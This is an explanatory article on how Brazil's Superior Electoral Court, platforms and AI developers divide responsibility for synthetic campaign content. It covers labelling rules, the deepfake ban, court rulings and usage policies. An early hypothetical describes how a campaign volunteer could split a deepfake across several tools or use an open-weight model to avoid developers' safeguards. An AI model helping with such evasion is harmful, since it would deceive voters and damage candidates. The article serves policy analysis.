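# Synthetic Campaign Content: How Electoral Authorities and AI Developers Divide Responsibility

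## Who can act on a synthetic campaign video, and Brazil's electoral court

Synthetic campaign content is text, image, audio or video that someone makes or alters with artificial intelligence (AI) to help or harm a candidate or party. People worry most about deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's image, voice or speech. Much of the rest is ordinary campaigning, such as a jingle, a translated speech or a cartoon of an opponent. Electoral authorities make binding rules about this content. Developers, the companies that build AI models or offer them to users, set contract terms, called usage policies, on what customers may do with their tools. Platforms such as Instagram, X and TikTok distribute the content.

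Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, known by its Portuguese initials TSE, organises national elections, issues binding rules for them and judges the disputes that follow. In 2026 it also required AI developers to file plans showing how they would meet its rules.

### From the prompt to the voter

In a hypothetical election for governor, a campaign volunteer wants a video of the rival candidate announcing that she will close the state's public hospitals. The election is two weeks away, and the rival has never said anything like this.

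The volunteer uploads a photograph of the rival and a minute of her recorded voice to a commercial video generator, then types the script. At this point, the developer is the only outsider who can see what is happening. Its systems hold the prompt, the photograph, the account details and the finished clip. It can refuse the request, suspend the account, or mark the file as AI-made with signed metadata or an invisible watermark. But it lacks the context to tell whether a speech about closing hospitals is a fabrication, a satire or a film student's exercise. It also may not know whether the person uploading a candidate's face opposes her or works for her and wants an avatar to save filming time.

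A careful volunteer can show developers even less by cloning the voice with one company's tool, animating an unnamed woman at a lectern with another's, and joining the pieces in an ordinary editing program. Neither company then handles the whole fake. If the volunteer runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on a home computer, no developer sees the request. Any limits the developer trained into the model still apply until someone removes them.

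Once the clip is on the volunteer's laptop, the developer cannot recall it and can do little more than close the account, check a suspect file for its watermark, or give records to a court. For perhaps a few hours, the video exists only on that laptop and in the campaign's group chat, where people know that it is fake and what it is for. They can still delete it and lose nothing. Nobody who handles the video later has as good a chance to stop it, which is the best argument for rules that penalize candidates as well as companies.

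The volunteer then posts the video on Instagram from an account with no visible tie to the campaign. The platform can see the file, the caption, the account's history, how fast views are rising and whether anyone is paying to show the video to more people (boosting), but it cannot see the prompt. Unless origin data survived the editing, its staff and software must guess from the picture and sound whether AI made the clip. They cannot establish from the clip alone whether the rival ever said those words. The platform can still block the upload, label the post, rank it lower, take it down or refuse payment for boosting.

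Within an hour other people have downloaded the video, cropped it, added captions and filmed it off a screen. Software matches exact copies easily and altered copies less reliably. Someone shares a copy on WhatsApp, where messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them. WhatsApp can limit how many chats a user forwards a message to, ban accounts that send in bulk, and examine messages that recipients report. It cannot search private chats for the clip, so it cannot delete every copy there.

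A judge usually acts last, after the rival's lawyers file a link to the video, a copy of it and an explanation of why the speech is false. Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *TSE defende integridade do voto e regras rígidas para IA* (2026) reports that Justice Dias Toffoli of the TSE told a regional seminar in July 2026 that Brazilian electoral judges may also act without a complaint. Either way, somebody has to notice the video first. The judge can order the platform to remove it and can punish the campaign if evidence shows that the campaign was responsible. But voters who have already watched the video may never hear that a court took it down.

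### Making, publishing and spreading

The video can be controlled when it is made, when it is published and as it spreads, but the people who know the most about it are not those with the most power to stop it. The volunteer knows how and why the video was made but doesn't want to stop it. The developer can see it being made but doesn't know its purpose, while the platform can see who it reaches but not how it was made. The judge has the most authority but learns of the video only after it has begun to do harm.

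An electoral authority could regulate only the creation of synthetic videos, by requiring AI developers to block fakes of candidates. This can stop a fake before it deceives anyone. But the rule binds only companies the authority can reach, and it doesn't cover real footage edited to reverse its meaning. Developers who must decide without context will also block some lawful satire and allow some fakes whose prompts name no one.

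A rule on publishing requires whoever posts a synthetic video to label it or not post it at all. Campaigns have good reason to obey, because they can be identified and could lose their candidacy. Anonymous accounts have much less reason, so labels will probably appear most often on the content that needs them least.

Removal duties target the spread of a synthetic video. Their one large advantage is that they apply regardless of which tool made the video or who posted it. However, they take effect only once the video is circulating, and they don't reach encrypted chats.

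Rules at all three points narrow these gaps but do not close them. Someone can make a video at home with an open-weight model and send it to a few family groups without going through a developer's filter or a platform's upload check, and a judge may never learn of it. The video will have a small audience at first, but it can spread if people forward it, and the forwarding cap is then almost the only control left.

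Brazil's electoral courts gained their experience by working with platforms, where content is published and spread. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, from March 2026, the electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser described memorandums and information exchanges with social media companies going back to 2018. No similar arrangement yet existed with OpenAI, and Neisser did not expect one in time for the 2026 vote. The rules for 2026 nonetheless put duties directly on AI companies, which João Victor Archegas of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro called a significant expansion. They also address judges' inability to see the prompt behind a video. Where manipulation is hard to prove, the court may require the person who posted the video, and potentially the platform, to explain how it was made.

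### The Superior Electoral Court

Judges run Brazil's elections because of the fraud that marked the Old Republic (1889–1930), when Congress itself verified who had won. According to Neisser, the movement that took power in 1930 reasoned that legislators had a direct interest in the outcome, while unelected judges seemed more impartial.

Getúlio Vargas, who headed the provisional government, signed the first Electoral Code on 24 February 1932. It created a separate set of electoral courts and made them responsible for every stage of elections, from registering voters and organising polling stations to counting votes and proclaiming the winners, according to *O primeiro Código Eleitoral*, by the regional electoral court of Minas Gerais (TRE-MG). The 1934 Constitution placed these courts inside the judiciary, according to TRE-MG's *A instituição da Justiça Eleitoral*. Vargas abolished them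 in 1937, along with political parties and free elections, and they returned only in 1945, as his dictatorship ended. *The Court of Democracy* (2024), the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's own history, treats the design as a success that has changed little since the 1930s.

The TSE has seven members. Three come from the Supreme Court and two from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law. The other two are lawyers whom the president appoints from lists that the Supreme Court prepares. No member serves more than four years. This turnover prevents any group from becoming entrenched, but, as Neisser conceded, it also makes the case law fluctuate. The Brazilian Report's *Draft electoral rules suggest a laissez-faire approach to the 2026 vote* contrasted Alexandre de Moraes's interventionist approach in 2022 with the different approach it predicted from Kassio Nunes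 Marques, who presided over the court during the 2026 election. A company planning how to comply has to consider both the written rule and who will interpret it that year.

Brazil has 27 regional electoral courts below the TSE, one for each state and one for the Federal District, and 2,637 electoral judges below those. Under the Elections Law, Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 9.504* (1997), where a complaint is filed depends on the office being contested. Complaints in municipal elections go to the local electoral judge, those about governors and members of Congress to the regional court, and those about the presidency straight to the TSE. The lawyers in the invented hospital case would file with their state's regional court. If the volunteer had faked a presidential candidate, they would file with the TSE.

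Brazil's electoral courts have power over candidates because they both organise elections and judge disputes about them. They register candidacies, share out free broadcast time, check campaign accounts and certify the winners. They also decide whether a campaign's synthetic video was illegal, and Toffoli warned in July 2026 that those who abused AI would lose their mandates. Candidates depend on the courts throughout the race, but a developer abroad may not need anything from them.

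Other countries often give the jobs of running elections and judging disputes over them to separate bodies. The Australian Electoral Commission runs federal elections, but the High Court, sitting as the Court of Disputed Returns, hears challenges to the results. A commission like this could ask a platform to act on the hospital video or take the matter to court, but it could not decide the case itself.

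The TSE has two other powers. It answers questions from federal authorities and national parties, but only in the abstract, so a party may ask whether candidates can campaign through avatars but not about a particular avatar. It can also issue resolutions, and it used this power to make Brazil's AI rules. Article 105 of the law that the Congresso Nacional passed in 1997 allows the TSE to issue resolutions with the instructions needed to carry out that law, after a public hearing with the parties. Only resolutions issued by 5 March of the election year apply to that year's vote. Under the same article, the court may not restrict rights or set penalties other than those already in the law.

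Interpretations differ on how far the court's power to issue rules extends to AI. Neisser read it as a power to supply practical detail, without creating new penalties, crimes or unlawful acts, though he added that a 2009 reform had widened it for digital technology. Toffoli read it more broadly, saying that the law delegates the adjustment of technological rules to the court, which can respond faster than Congress can. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, accepted resolutions that spell out existing law but called the regulation of AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory", since no statute clearly covers it. The doubt is reasonable, because a ban on new synthetic videos of candidates around voting day, even labelled ones, is hard to describe as a mere detail of a law from 1997.

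Precedent favours the TSE, however. In October 2022 the Supreme Court upheld a resolution the TSE had issued between the two rounds of that year's election, months after the March date. The resolution banned false claims that damaged the integrity of the vote and let the TSE give platforms as little as two hours to remove them. The broader objection remains that no single body should write the rules, run the election and judge the disputes. Silva wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Brasília on whether this accumulation of powers fits the constitution.

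### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Brazil votes every two years on the first Sunday of October, alternating between municipal and general elections. If no candidate for president or governor wins more than half of the valid votes, the top two compete in a runoff on the last Sunday of the month. Mayoral races follow the same rule in municipalities with more than 200,000 voters.

Brazil's municipal elections of 6 and 27 October 2024 were the country's first under specific rules on AI, as The Brazilian Report noted. Complaints went first to local judges, each dealing with mayors and councillors in one place, so many different judges made the early decisions on deepfakes.

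*Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that on Monday 2 March the TSE unanimously approved its AI rules for the 2026 general election. The court published the package that Wednesday, a day before the deadline. In the election, voters chose a president, governors, senators, and federal, state and district deputies.

Senator Flávio Bolsonaro of the Liberal Party, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, led the first round of the presidential race on 4 October with about 47 percent of the valid votes. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party had about 45 percent. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 percent to 48.21, with 99.99 percent of the votes counted, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted*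 (Santos, 2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 million votes. In his victory speech, Lula called for stronger digital regulation and spoke of having defeated foreign interference through digital platforms.

Bolsonaro refused to concede. The objection he announced that night concerned polling hours, not synthetic content. A last-minute decision had extended voting by two hours, amid what PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) described as chaos at some polling places. Bolsonaro argued that the order, issued by Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin, treated voters unequally, according to Senado Notícias' *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026). He later dropped his request to annul the election and sought instead to have Lula's ticket struck down, Correio do Povo's *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste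 de pedir anulação da eleição* (2026) reported.

On 4 December the TSE unanimously approved the accounts of Lula's campaign, and RedeTV!'s *Julgamento unânime do TSE destrava diplomação de Lula e Alckmin* (2026) gave 10 December as the date for certifying him and his vice-president, Geraldo Alckmin. Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE aprova contas da campanha eleitoral da chapa de Lula e Alckmin* (2026) reported that the court also approved the final vote totals. Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027.

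## What Brazil's rules forbid and who must obey each one

The rules for the 2026 campaign are in Resolution 23.610, which the TSE adopted in December 2019 to regulate electoral propaganda, the legal term for material that seeks votes, whether or not anyone pays to spread it. Most of the AI rules date from the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), which Justice Cármen Lúcia drafted ahead of that year's municipal elections. Nunes Marques drafted the next set of changes, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), after a public hearing and 326 suggestions. Both texts amend the 2019 resolution, so the AI articles are numbered 9-B, 9-C and so on, following the original article 9.

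In 2024, the court defined synthetic content as any image, video, audio, text or virtual object that digital technology has generated or significantly modified. Few of the duties apply to all such content.

### Labels, the blackout window and the deepfake ban

If AI made or altered the images or sounds in a piece of propaganda, article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for the piece to disclose this and name the technology. The notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible. An audio clip must start with the notice, a still image needs a visible mark and a mention in the audio description, a video needs both the audio and still-image notices, and a leaflet needs the notice on every printed side. A speech drafted by a chatbot for the candidate to read aloud seems to need no label, because the article concerns images and sounds.

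Campaigns can skip the label when they touch up picture or sound quality, design logos and title sequences, or use familiar marketing techniques. The TSE's example of such a technique is a composite photograph in which a candidate and a supporter appear to have posed together. This exemption is generous enough that a candidate for mayor can print a picture of herself beside a governor who supports her but has never met her, without telling voters it is a montage.

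A campaign may also use a chatbot or avatar to talk to voters if it discloses this. Neither may impersonate the candidate or any other real person.

When a campaign breaks these rules, the platform must take the content down immediately, with or without a judge's order. Article 9-H lets a judge add a fine to the removal for fabricated falsehoods and deepfakes, but it does not mention missing labels.

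In 2026 the court added the blackout window, as paragraph 3-A of article 9-B. From 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or boost new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. For the first round, on Sunday 4 October, the window ran from Thursday to Monday. Nunes Marques said the purpose was to keep out unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election. A flattering, clearly labelled AI portrait of a candidate posted on the Friday would have broken the rule, as would a fake confession. The ban does not cover material that was already online, but the TSE did not define "new", so a campaign that re-edited an August clip on that Friday could not be sure whether it was allowed to post it.

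Article 9-C contains two bans. The opening paragraph bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts, but a complainant must show that the content could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. Paragraph 1, the deepfake ban, has no such condition. It forbids using digitally generated or manipulated audio or video to help or harm a candidacy if it creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, whether living, dead or fictitious, even with permission. Read literally, this stops a candidate from cloning her own voice to greet each town by name.

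Article 9-B implies that campaigns may use labelled AI video, but the deepfake ban in article 9-C makes almost any AI video showing a person illegal, even with a label. Much of the litigation in 2026 was about where one rule stops and the other starts. The invented hospital video clearly breaks both parts of article 9-C, with or without a label, because it attributes a false announcement to a real candidate.

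On paper the penalties are severe. A breach of article 9-C counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or, after the election, their office. It also calls for an inquiry under article 323 of the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime to spread false claims about parties or candidates, or to produce, offer or sell a false video about them. Article 57-D of the Elections Law sets the fine at R$5,000 to R$30,000. A companion text, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), goes further and classes any synthetic content that breaks electoral rules as misuse of the media. A missing label can therefore become part of a case for removing a candidate, even though it carries no fine of its own.

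Two days before the official campaign began on 16 August, it was still unclear whether judges would go that far. Fuzeira (2026), in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*, reported that members of the court disagreed about how broadly the ban applied and were unsure how to punish campaigns that used AI.

### What platforms must do, and who has to prove what

Articles 9-D and 9-E apply to application providers, the Brazilian legal category for companies that offer internet services. Article 9-D requires those that carry political content to adopt and publish measures against notoriously false or seriously decontextualised claims that could affect the integrity of the electoral process. The measures include suitable terms of use, channels for complaints, changes to recommendation systems and, in election years, an assessment of the service's effect on the election. A platform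 that detects such a claim, or learns of one from a user, must stop boosting it, stop paying for it and cut off access to it without waiting for a court order. If someone paid to spread the claim, the court can order the platform to show a correction, free of charge, to an audience of the same size.

These are duties of care, which require a platform to take reasonable steps, but the article sets no penalty for a platform whose steps fall short. A fake about rigged voting machines clearly affects the integrity of the process, but it is doubtful that article 9-D covers a fake in which a candidate promises to close hospitals, since that is a lie about her rather than about the voting process.

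Article 9-E has more force because, during the electoral period, it makes platforms share civil and administrative liability with the person who posted certain kinds of content if they do not remove it immediately. The 2024 list covered attacks on democracy, falsehoods about the vote, threats against election officials, hate speech and AI content without the required label. In 2026 the TSE widened the last item to cover synthetic content that violates any of the resolution's bans, including deepfakes and synthetic content posted during the blackout window. It also added political violence against women and copies of content that a court had already ordered removed.

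A platform becomes liable for copies once it knows of the original order, so its lawyers can tell when liability begins. The article sets no such starting point for deepfakes. "Immediately" might be counted from the upload, the first complaint or a moderator's first look at the clip, and these can be days apart, so a cautious company will remove whatever looks doubtful. The justices also told platforms to set up a dedicated reporting channel for candidates and parties, and a platform that received a complaint through it would struggle to claim it didn't know about the content.

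Under article 33, the rules on propaganda do not apply to messages that individuals send consensually in private or in restricted groups. The volunteer in the hospital example who sends the clip to family groups as a last resort therefore breaks none of these rules, and neither do relatives who forward it there.

Under Article 9-I, a judge may shift the burden of proof, giving reasons, when technical difficulty makes it excessively burdensome for the complainant to prove manipulation. A candidate might, for example, have only a convincing video and her own word that she never gave the speech. Once the burden shifts, the respondent must show at which stages of production AI was used, how it worked there, and that the information is true. The electoral courts can also sign agreements with universities for forensic help. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, listed the shifted burden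 among its reservations about the new rules, along with the blackout window and platform liability.

The rule works best against a campaign, because a campaign has the project files. An individual who reposted the clip does not know how it was made and could lose the case for that reason alone, unless the judge uses the discretion the article allows to prevent it.

### The paragraph aimed at AI services

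Paragraph 1-C of article 28, which the TSE added in 2026, is the only rule in the resolution specifically for companies that offer AI systems. These companies may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even when a user asks. They may not give opinions, indicate a preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, including in automated answers. Their tools may not create or alter images with sex or nudity involving a candidate, or produce electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

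João Victor Archegas, the technology researcher, told Courthouse News that compliance could require structural changes to AI systems, because a developer cannot easily make a separate version of a model for one election period. The broad wording also makes compliance harder. A voter who asks which candidates want to expand public hospitals wants information, not a ranking, but any answer that lists three names in order looks like one.

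Strangely, the list omits what people fear most, which is an ordinary speech faked in a candidate's face and voice. The volunteer asked a commercial generator for one in which the rival makes a false promise about hospitals. The video contains no nudity, recommends no vote, and is hardly violence against women. A judge could stretch the phrase about disfavouring a candidate to cover it. But Nunes Marques explained that part of the rule as a way to stop algorithms from interfering in how voters decide, which seems aimed at chatbots that give advice. On this more natural reading, the campaign breaks an electoral rule by using the deepfake, but the company whose tool generated it does not break one by doing so.

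The TSE also left out any sanction. Paragraph 1-C comes with no fine, no liability for damages and no suspension of the service. The other provisions fill the gap poorly:

- Article 9-E makes companies liable for leaving content and accounts online. That suits a social network much better than a chatbot whose answer one person reads once.
- Article 28 has a general fine, borrowed from article 57-B of the Elections Law, but it falls on the user responsible for the content and on any beneficiary who knew about it. A developer is normally neither.
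- Under article 125-B, companies must file compliance plans that cover article 28, but the stated price of having no plan is exclusion from selling boosted electoral content. A developer that sells none loses nothing.

A judge could presumably still order a developer to stop and set a daily fine for disobedience. The fine would apply only to disobeying the order, not to the recommendations the chatbot had already given. For a company such as Google, which runs both YouTube and the Gemini chatbot, nearly all the legal risk comes from the platform business.

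### How the TSE has read the deepfake ban

Two decisions made four months apart are in tension. The earlier one arose from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. The candidate Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video, made with AI, in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo each appeared to say "Closed with Leitão", a literal translation of a phrase meaning roughly that they were with him. A judge fined Leitão R$15,000, but the regional court cancelled the fine because it could not see how such a clip would help or harm any candidacy.

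A single justice of the TSE restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court, which unanimously rejected his appeal on 8 May 2026 in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). Leitão had argued that the video was a crudely edited joke that could not deceive anyone. He pointed out that regional courts required a deepfake to look plausible, and that the Supreme Court protects satire. He also argued that the deepfake ban was subordinate to the opening paragraph of article 9-C, which requires potential harm. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the full court's decision, answered that the ban is "objective". Once a campaign has falsified digital content for electoral ends, nobody has to prove that it could mislead a voter.

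The practical case for this reading is that electoral judges all over the country have to decide such complaints within days, and asking whether AI altered a voice is easier than guessing how gullible voters are. But it also makes an obvious joke about Taylor Swift the same offence as the hospital video, and only the size of the fine distinguishes them.

In August the court ruled against another AI video without relying on the deepfake ban. Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy, had posted an Instagram clip of a football match in which Lula's team thrashed Flávio Bolsonaro's, with a caption that linked the Bolsonaros to organised crime. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked for its removal. In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the justices unanimously upheld André Mendonça's order to take it down, because the figures looked real and Farias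 had not labelled them. Mendonça stressed that satire and harsh criticism remained lawful. He barred Farias from reposting the clip without a label, which implies that a labelled version would have been acceptable. Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but wrote separately that the clip also broke the deepfake ban. On that view, it would have been unlawful even with a label.

By then the court already had a harder case before it. The Liberal Party nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president at its convention on 25 July. The Supreme Court had sentenced his father, Jair, to 27 years in prison for leading a coup attempt, and he was under house arrest on humanitarian grounds (Correio Braziliense, 2026). The party showed an AI version of him instead. According to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), the simulated ex-president said an arbitrary decision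 had jailed and silenced him, and asked supporters to receive his son "with open arms".

The federation of parties around Lula's Workers' Party asked the TSE to remove the video and punish its use. Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers replied that his party had announced that the video was made with AI and had watermarked it. They called it a "technological puppet" that deceived no one and made no explicit request for votes (Mac Cord and Souza, 2026). Within days, senior judges disagreed in public, with Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court on one side and Nunes Marques on the other (Correio Braziliense, *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*, 2026).

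Under the Fortaleza reading, the watermark and the announcement would have been irrelevant. On 25 August Mendonça proposed a narrower test, under which only audio and video realistic enough to create a false impression of authenticity would count as a deepfake (Fonseca, 2026, *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*).

The court voted 4–3 against punishment on 1 September. Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira formed the majority. Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. Nunes Marques reasoned that the message had gone to party members at a party event, without an explicit request for votes, and that streaming the convention online did not automatically make it propaganda aimed at voters. The dissenters held that the court should weigh the AI manipulation itself, whether or not the video asked for votes.

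The justices also defined a deepfake, for future cases, as synthetic content, made or manipulated with AI or equivalent technology, that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictitious person and is realistic enough to pass for a real recording. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026) also reported that the majority required realism and verisimilitude. Accounts differ on what the 5–2 vote settled. AP (2026) reported it as the vote on the definition, while Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) and TVT News reported it as a vote on a separate point, that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda. If Meio News and TVT News are right, Aranha accepted that limit and presumably still considered the convention video propaganda.

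The new definition does not openly contradict the Fortaleza decision, because a judge can require a clip to be realistic without asking for proof that it deceived voters. Still, Leitão's main defence, that his video was crude, failed in May but might have won him the case under the September test. Three of the four justices in the September majority had joined the unanimous ruling against him.

The majority's view of propaganda is harder to defend. Under article 3-C, which the TSE added in 2024, articles 9-B and 9-C also govern political content published outside the campaign period. A candidate's launch with a message from his father looks like the sort of content the justices had in mind. They also decided in 2024 that a request for votes can count as explicit without the words "vote for" if other words carry the same meaning. "Receive him with open arms", said about a man becoming a presidential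 candidate that day, comes close to such a request. A party that wants to use a realistic deepfake now has a fairly clear way to do so, by showing it at the convention and streaming the event. Reposting the clip after 16 August is riskier, because by then it is hard to call the message anything but propaganda.

### Whether the court can make these rules by resolution

The TSE accepts at least part of Neisser's objection that a resolution may not create new penalties, crimes or unlawful acts. In the vote that accompanied the TSE's text on electoral offences, Nunes Marques acknowledged that the court may not restrict rights or invent sanctions.

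The court says its rules rest on existing law. In both the 2024 and the 2026 amendments, it cited article 57-J of the Elections Law, in which Congress told it to regulate online campaigning in line with the technology of each election. For the penalties, it pointed to other existing provisions. The fine comes from the Elections Law and the crime from the Electoral Code, and misuse of the media was a ground for removing candidates long before deepfakes existed.

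This is truer of some penalties than of others. Congress wrote the fine in article 57-D as part of a rule against anonymous online campaigning, but Leitão had posted the celebrity video on a profile under his own name. The TSE relied on its earlier case law, under which the fine also covers abuses of free expression such as insulting, defamatory or knowingly false propaganda. So Congress set the amount, but the court extended the fine to named users and then applied it to conduct that no statute describes.

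The penalty of losing office is more open to legal challenge. Read literally, Article 9-C makes every deepfake an abuse of power for which the candidate loses the registration or the seat. But Congress's 1990 law on ineligibility requires judges to weigh how serious the circumstances were before they find abuse. A judge who removed a mayor over one trivial TikTok video without doing so would be applying a harsher rule than Congress made. The justices seem to have noticed this conflict, because in the 2026 text on electoral offences they made abuse of power depend on the circumstances of the case.

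None of this answers the other part of Neisser's objection, about new unlawful acts. No statute forbids a campaign from using a realistic, labelled, authorised AI video of its own candidate, and none forbids a chatbot from naming the candidate closest to a user's views. Paragraph 1-C carries no sanction, so it may not violate the rule against new penalties. But it is still a ban on speech that Congress never enacted, and the Elections Law also bars the court from restricting rights. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in favour of the TSE's removal powers supports the TSE here but doesn't settle the matter, because that case concerned false claims about the integrity of the vote, which are much easier to justify restricting than an honest answer from a chatbot.

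### Platform liability after June 2025

Platforms have a similar objection to Article 9-E, which makes them liable if they fail to remove content immediately. That liability goes well beyond what two earlier provisions impose. Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order, and the Elections Law has a comparable rule for boosted content.

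On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that article 19 was partly unconstitutional. Until Congress legislates, platforms can be liable for much unlawful content after being notified of it, even without a court order. The court presumes they are liable when the content appears in paid advertising or is spread by networks of bots. Platforms also have a duty of care to prevent the mass circulation of the gravest content, such as attacks on democracy and child sexual abuse material. Liability for attacks on a person's honour still requires a court order.

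The justices exempted elections from this scheme. Their new reading of article 19 does not affect electoral legislation or the TSE's normative acts. IDP's *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a research report from a Brasília law school, also reads the ruling as preserving the electoral regime.

The same kind of fake video can fall under two standards. If someone fakes a speech to disgrace a hospital director who is not a candidate, and she sues over the attack on her honour, the platform is liable only if it ignores a court order. If the target is a candidate and the video is propaganda during the electoral period, article 9-E applies and the platform must act immediately.

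The exemption is also the TSE's best support for regulating platforms by resolution, since the Supreme Court said its ruling would not displace legislation or the TSE's normative acts. That support is limited, because the justices were ruling on the Marco Civil and did not review article 9-E, and the TSE wrote the broader 2026 version eight months later. Two of the three dissenters in 2025, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, then sat on the TSE during the 2026 campaign and had to apply a stricter regime than the one they had voted against.

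### Duties and sanctions

The table lists the main duties as they stood after the September ruling. Most apply to campaigns or platforms, and candidates face the heaviest sanctions.

| Duty | Who must obey | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI images and sounds (9-B) | Whoever is responsible for the propaganda | Use of AI-made or AI-altered images or sound, outside the exemptions | Immediate removal; possible case for misuse of the media |
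| No simulated conversation with a real person (9-B §3) | Campaigns | Use of a chatbot or avatar to talk to voters | Removal or shutdown of the service; possible case for misuse of the media |
| Blackout window (9-B §3-A) | Anyone who publishes, reposts or boosts | New synthetic content using a candidate or public figure, from 72 hours before to 24 hours after the vote | Immediate removal; possible case for misuse of the media |
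| Field for declaring AI use (9-B §5) | Platforms that sell political boosting | Offering the service | None stated |
| No fabricated falsehoods (9-C) | Campaigns and others who make propaganda | Notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts that could damage the election | Removal; fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000; loss of candidacy or office; criminal inquiry |
| No deepfakes (9-C §1) | Campaigns and others who make propaganda | Realistic synthetic audio or video of a person, used to help or harm a candidacy | Same as for fabricated falsehoods |
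| Duty of care (9-D) | Platforms that carry political content | Continuous; urgent once the platform detects or hears of a falsehood about the electoral process | None stated, though a court can order free corrections |
| Immediate removal (9-E) | Platforms | Listed risk content during the electoral period, including unlawful synthetic content and copies | Civil and administrative liability shared with the poster |
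| Explain how the content came about (9-I) | Whoever answers the complaint | A reasoned decision by the judge to shift the burden of proof | Risk of losing the case |
| No voting advice, sexual images of candidates or advertising that is political violence against women (28 §1-C) | Companies that offer AI systems | Any such output, even at a user's request | None stated |

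## What AI developers' usage policies forbid and how well they hold

Brazil's rules for AI services do not mention an ordinary speech faked in a candidate's voice. The main thing stopping the campaign volunteer from generating a fake video about closing hospitals is therefore the usage policy, a contract that the developer alone writes, revises and interprets. The large developers all forbid that video. They differ on honest campaigning, so the choice of developer matters more to a campaign that obeys the law than to one that breaks it.

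### From the 2024 accord to separate policies

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, companies including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. The pledge was voluntary and covered only that year's elections.

ITS Rio's *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026) cites a survey of that year by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which found that people used generative AI to make content for disinformation, attacks on reputations or attempts to confuse voters in about 80 percent of countries with competitive elections. The accord therefore failed to keep AI fakes out of the year's campaigns. This doesn't prove that the signatories broke their word, because a count of countries doesn't show how many fakes there were or whose tools made them.

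OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024 and still attaches origin data to its images. It is less clear whether OpenAI still declines requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. Early in 2024 it said that DALL·E, its image generator at the time, did so, but *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) contains no such promise.

In 2024, OpenAI did not let anyone build applications for campaigning or lobbying, because it was still working out how well its tools could persuade individuals. Anthropic (2024) forbade customers to use its chatbot, Claude, to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations. In August 2025, Anthropic replaced this blanket ban with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, after users complained that the ban obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing.

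OpenAI kept its ban on political campaigning and came to depend on it more. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used the models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in its 29 October version, still prohibited political campaigning outright, along with election interference and "demobilization", meaning efforts to keep people from voting.

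### The election clauses in late 2026

OpenAI explains its ban on political campaigning in a help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, revised around the end of August 2026. The page defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even by implication. The rule applies to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

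OpenAI allows a candidate's staff to use ChatGPT to summarise polls, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, posts or personalised advertisements for distribution, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. The ban applies even if a person checks each message before it goes out. OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled", but its banned examples include posts without giving a minimum number, so a single Instagram post for a large audience may count.

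Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now takes nearly the opposite approach, allowing campaign material if it is honest. Customers may not fabricate statements or endorsements, or make synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, election authority or news outlet without disclosing that it is synthetic. They also may not spread falsehoods about candidates or voting procedures. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, this version took effect on 12 November 2026, so the previous version applied during both rounds of Brazil's election.

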